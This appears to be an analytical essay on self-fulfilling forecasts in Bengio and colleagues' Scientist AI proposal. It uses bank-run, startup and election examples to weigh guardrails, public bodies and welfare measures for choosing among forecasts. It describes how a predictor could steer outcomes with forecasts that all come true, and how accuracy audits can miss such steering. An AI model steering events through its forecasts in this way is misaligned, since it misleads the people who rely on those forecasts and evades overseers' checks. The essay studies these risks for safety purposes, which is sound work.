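Choosing among true forecasts can give a system a lot of power. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent that it will move right comes true. A predictor that wanted the marker at +10 could forecast 75 per cent when the marker was to the left of that point and 25 per cent when it was to the right. Starting from zero, the marker would arrive after 20 turns on average, and every forecast would have been correct.

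Bengio and colleagues try to train a predictor that does not choose its forecasts for their effects. It learns from a fixed collection of records, which separate measured or proven facts from things that people have merely claimed. Its developers score it on how closely it matches the probabilities that those records support. They may not reward, penalise or select a version of it because of what its published answers bring about. This rules out some choices that look innocent, such as a newspaper trying out two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts led to fewer bank runs. The developers may record what happened after a forecast, but only as ordinary data for training a later version.

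A predictor trained perfectly in this way would treat mirror-image futures alike, so it could not pull the marker towards +10 without pulling it equally towards −10 from the other side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry would not stop it from holding the marker at zero.

They also argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. But a single error may be enough to cause a bank run. If the predictor wrongly estimates that a forecast of 10 per cent would lead to a 16 per cent chance of a run, the scaffold may discard that forecast as inconsistent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the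 safety argument does not cover. The predictor also still has some influence over the choice, because the scaffold relies on its estimates.

### What the scaffold can choose by

Bengio and colleagues call a forecast $q$ performatively consistent if the predictor would still give it after taking account of its publication:

$$q = Q(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $y$ is the event and $x$ is the background information. The "do" means that the predictor treats publication as an action that changes only what happens afterwards, rather than as a clue about what has already happened. If it treated a published forecast of 90 per cent as a clue, it might infer that somebody had discovered bad loans at the bank.

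A consistent forecast is therefore self-fulfilling if the predictor's estimates are right. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses among them, and if none are, it can publish one that is nearly consistent.

The scaffold may judge the predictor as a whole, for example by its results on fixed tests or by its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the frequency of events in the data. It may also judge a particular forecast, for example by the gap between the forecast and the estimate that follows from publishing it, or by the predicted chance of a specified harm.

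Most of these criteria cannot distinguish between the newspaper's forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent, because all three come from the same predictor and have a gap of zero.

The gap between a forecast and the resulting probability can be uninformative even when no forecast is self-fulfilling. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example where the event is always one percentage point more likely than any forecast up to 50 per cent, and one point less likely than any higher forecast. Every forecast therefore misses by one point, even though different forecasts can lead to very different probabilities of the event. If the event were a bank run, announcing 0 per cent would make the chance of a run 1 per cent, while announcing 100 per cent would make it 99 per cent.

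Calibration does no better in this example. A forecaster who switched at random between forecasts of 50 per cent and slightly more would be almost perfectly calibrated, and the bank would fail half the time. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, but these can be the least accurate forecasts available.

That leaves predicted harm, which Bengio and colleagues use in two ways. A guardrail withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of the harm too much compared with publishing nothing. The scaffold can also select the consistent forecast that makes the harm least likely. Suppose the chance of a run without a forecast is 40 per cent, and the guardrail withholds any forecast that at least doubles the odds.

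| Forecast | Odds of a run, compared with no forecast | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One sixth as high | Allows it |
| 60% | 2.25 times as high | Withholds it |
| 90% | 13.5 times as high | Withholds it |

The guardrail alone would not bring about the calm outcome. If the scaffold had already chosen the 90 per cent forecast, the guardrail would block it and leave the chance of a run at 40 per cent. Depositors benefit from the calm forecast only if the scaffold compares the candidate forecasts and picks the least harmful one.

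The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. If silence alarmed depositors so much that it led to a run 95 per cent of the time, even a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of a run would pass the guardrail, because it would make a run less likely than silence would.

The harm criterion may not favour any of the three forecasts for the founder whose startup could have a 10, 80 or 90 per cent chance of success. Bengio and colleagues leave designers to specify the harm, and their examples include escape from human oversight and a dangerous concentration of resources. None of the three forecasts makes either of these noticeably more likely.

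A broader definition of harm could even lead the designers to choose the worst forecast. Suppose investors put in nothing after a forecast of 10 per cent and £5 million after a forecast of 90 per cent, and the designers count any loss above £1 million as a harm. The pessimistic forecast carries no risk, because nobody has invested, while the optimistic one carries a 10 per cent risk. Counting the startup's failure as a harm would reverse the choice, but then a rival firm could ask why its own failure did not count. Choosing forecasts only to avoid harm works well for banks because the better outcome there is the absence of a disaster.

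### Letting a public body choose

The developers could instead give the list of self-fulfilling forecasts to a publicly accountable body, such as a deposit insurer, and let it decide which one to publish. The body could weigh benefits as well as harms, and would have to explain its decisions. It should probably not show depositors the whole list, because a wide range of forecasts may alarm them more than no forecast.

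But this could give officials unintended power. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that a forecast giving the government either a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of re-election would be accurate if published. Whoever chose the forecast would then strongly influence who won. The body's remit would therefore have to be limited to a short list of questions in which its members have no stake. For elections, it seems safer to use a method that leaves officials no choice between forecasts, or to publish no official forecast at all.

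Auditors could not detect abuse by checking the accuracy of the forecasts. If the body published a 90 per cent chance of failure for every bank like the one in the newspaper example, nine in ten would fail and its record would look excellent. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about a system that directs traffic, which can look good because it has shaped the traffic patterns used to judge it. The auditors would need to see the forecasts the body rejected, perhaps after a delay so that publishing them did not cause the run the body had tried to avoid.

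The list may be hard to produce. For one bank, a computer can check all 101 whole-number percentages, but for 20 banks whose depositors watch one another, there are about $10^{40}$ combinations, too many to check one by one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining, which would lead the newspaper to 10 or 90 per cent, can fail to settle when predictions strongly affect outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that a single stable model may not exist in such cases, or may be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A public body might therefore have to choose from an incomplete list. It could still improve on the forecast it would otherwise have published, but could not promise that it had found the best one.

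### Choosing by a measure of welfare

Stating a measure of welfare in advance would leave officials less discretion. Researchers who study predictions that affect outcomes distinguish two relevant goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data its own use produces, as with a self-fulfilling forecast. It is performatively optimal if it gives the best result once its effects are included. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that there can be several stable models and that the optimal model may not be one of them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may also settle on a stable model that is worse than others or unfair.

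What counts as optimal depends on what the designers measure. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts forecasting, which aims for accuracy, with steering, which aims for good outcomes. The example of the newspaper and the bank shows how much these aims can differ.

| Aim | Forecast | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest forecasting error | 100% | 94.6% |
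| Fewest runs, using any forecast | About 1% | 8.1% |
| Fewest runs, using only self-fulfilling forecasts | 10% | 10% |

A forecaster who steers outcomes without any concern for truth would issue a false forecast that is slightly better for depositors than the true one. The gain of about two percentage points would probably not last, because people would notice that banks with a 1 per cent forecast failed 8 per cent of the time. Choosing the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the highest welfare gets most of the benefit without giving readers this reason to stop believing the forecasts.

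People may not agree on the measure, though. In the traffic example in *Agentic Digital Twins*, a moderate routing strategy is best by a measure that combines average journey time with how much journey times vary. The most aggressive strategy gives the shortest average journey but makes journey times unpredictable. A delivery firm and a commuter with a train to catch could reasonably disagree about which strategy is better.

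One answer is to choose by welfare only when almost everyone affected would prefer the same outcome, as depositors would in a bank that can pay them all. Another comes from Kim and Perdomo, who prove that a single predictor can supply near-optimal decisions for many objectives, including contradictory ones, if it estimates what would happen after each possible decision. People could then compare the decisions it supplies for each objective before choosing an objective, and the developers would not have to build a view of welfare into the predictor.

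### When the estimates are wrong

All these methods rely on an estimate of how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because only the forecast the oracle announces gets tested.

A small error in the newspaper's predictor can eliminate the calm forecast. Suppose the true chance of a run after every forecast is six percentage points higher than the predictor estimates, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent then leads to a 16 per cent chance of a run. If the newspaper corrects its forecast to 16 per cent, the chance rises to 19 per cent, and further corrections raise it to 100 per cent, which is now the only self-fulfilling forecast. Any uniform underestimate of more than 5.4 points has the same effect.

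The difference between a 16 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of failure would also take a long time to notice. Each bank either fails or survives, so the newspaper would need to publish the forecast for about 220 similar banks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

Kim and Perdomo's method learns from data in which decisions were assigned at random. A school could do this by offering extra lessons to randomly chosen pupils. To do the same for bank runs, a newspaper would have to tell customers of randomly chosen banks that a run was 90 per cent likely, which no regulator should allow. The method also assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else, but a forecast about one bank can frighten depositors at another.

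A cautious scaffold could allow for error by using the top of the plausible range. Heitzig suggests doing this for harm estimates, then deciding whether to publish, withhold, or refer the question to someone else. If the calm forecast might lead to a 7 to 16 per cent chance of a run, the scaffold would use 16. That is still far below the 40 per cent expected without a forecast, so publishing would make sense. But the newspaper should not then keep correcting the figure towards the latest estimate without checking where the corrections lead.

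### Whether the goals come back

A scaffold that picks forecasts for their effects is pursuing a goal, even if the predictor is not. Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be agentic, meaning that it pursues goals. In their view, the advantage is that people can inspect a goal written into the scaffold, whereas a goal that a neural network learned in training may be invisible.

How reassuring that is depends on what the scaffold is allowed to do. It has little freedom when picking one of three forecasts about a bank, but if it could pick any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent, turn after turn, it could move the marker wherever its criterion favoured. Auditors should check the criterion, how many options the scaffold has and how often it chooses. *AI Safety* (2026) argues for surrounding the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety does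 not depend on one component.

Commercial pressure could weaken these limits. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that developers who stop their AI from seeking out information will always be behind those who let it explore. It adds that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions. Someone outside the company should therefore have to approve changes to the scaffold's criteria. Commercial pressure is still no reason to let the predictor choose the forecast, since a developer under pressure to add goals could add them to the predictor too, where they would be harder to see.

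### Forecasting the effects of policies

A government could avoid choosing a forecast by using the predictor only to compare policies. It would adopt a policy that leads to the good outcome, such as guaranteeing deposits, and then publish a forecast.

However, the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues study may not show how much a policy achieves. With a guarantee, 25 per cent of depositors withdraw from Diamond's bank. Without a guarantee, forecasts that 25, 56.25 or 100 per cent will withdraw are all self-fulfilling. The guarantee therefore prevents between none and three quarters of depositors from withdrawing, and the predictor cannot narrow that range without assuming something about what people expect.

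A policy such as deposit insurance also costs more than a forecast. It encourages banks to take risks, and the government must be able to pay if the guarantee fails to reassure people, whereas publishing "10 per cent" costs almost nothing. But a guarantee that people trust gives each depositor a reason to wait even if they expect everyone else to panic, while a forecast works only if each depositor expects enough of the others to believe it. The policy is therefore the safer choice where a government can make a credible promise at a reasonable cost.

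Some cases have no suitable policy. Few governments, for example, would guarantee a startup's success. Its investors could sign a contract under which each pays only if the others do, which would remove the fear of investing alone. But such a contract covers money, not effort, and somebody has to organise it. A well-chosen forecast would be most useful in cases like this, where the harm criterion gives the least guidance.

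### Whether a chosen forecast is honest

Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", with answers that do not depend on how desirable their effects would be. A forecast that the scaffold picks because it prevents a run can be perfectly calibrated, but the choice to publish it is strategic. Readers may also wrongly assume that "10 per cent" is the only forecast the evidence supports.

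The newspaper could correct that impression by announcing that, when several forecasts would come true, it publishes the one with the fewest runs. The forecast need not lose its influence when readers know this. If depositors expect one another to rely on it, 10 per cent is still correct, and each has as much reason to leave their money in as before. The announcement might even help by making it obvious which outcome everyone else expects. A newspaper that published 1 per cent to reduce runs could not be so open, because readers who knew its rule would know that the figure was false. A useful test of a forecaster's honesty is therefore whether it could explain its method without losing its influence.

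Choosing the better forecast openly works only if the predictor estimates how people react to the forecast and the explanation together. Some depositors might hear "several forecasts would come true" as a warning, and a forecast of 10 per cent might then no longer be self-fulfilling.

### Whether people would follow the forecast

A forecast can select an outcome only if it changes what enough people do. In Diamond's bank, 75 of the 100 depositors can wait to withdraw. If 44 of them are certain to wait, all 75 do better by waiting, whatever the other 31 do. If 32 of them are certain to withdraw early, none of the 75 does better by waiting. An adviser trusted by 43 per cent of these depositors could therefore start a run, but would need the trust of about 59 per cent to be sure of preventing one.

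The evidence that forecasts have this much influence is indirect. Students in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment followed good recommendations more often than chance, but far from always. Posts on Twitter contributed to the bank runs of March 2023, which suggests that public messages can move depositors, at least towards panic. Kim and Perdomo describe American schools that use forecasts to find pupils at risk of dropping out. Those forecasts are meant to change outcomes, but they do so because the schools give the pupils extra help, which changes the fundamentals. The example is therefore not evidence that a forecast can determine which of two equilibria occurs.

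AI advisers might have more influence, because one system can advise many people at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models populations in which each person follows one of several AI advisers. The larger adviser's clients do better in every equilibrium of a game where people want to be in the majority, but worse in a prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, with ten players, the four clients of a medium-sized adviser do best, earning 12.25 each on average, compared with about 10 for the five clients of the largest adviser and nothing for the only client of the smallest. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that AI advice may not lead people to the best outcome, because an adviser that serves its own clients has no reason to choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

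People who use the same AI may also act alike without meaning to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes an experiment that could distinguish this unintended similarity from deliberate coordination. AI and human subjects answer open questions, such as naming any city in the world, after being told simply to pick an answer, to match one another or to differ. If AI subjects agree as often when told simply to pick as when told to match, their agreement comes from being similar rather than from trying to coordinate.

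A direct test of forecasts would give comparable groups different self-fulfilling forecasts and see whether each came true. It could use the version of Arifovic, Jiang and Xu's bank experiment in which some groups ran on the bank and others did not. If most groups given a forecast of calm stayed calm, and most groups given a forecast of a run ran, that would be good evidence that a forecaster can select the outcome.
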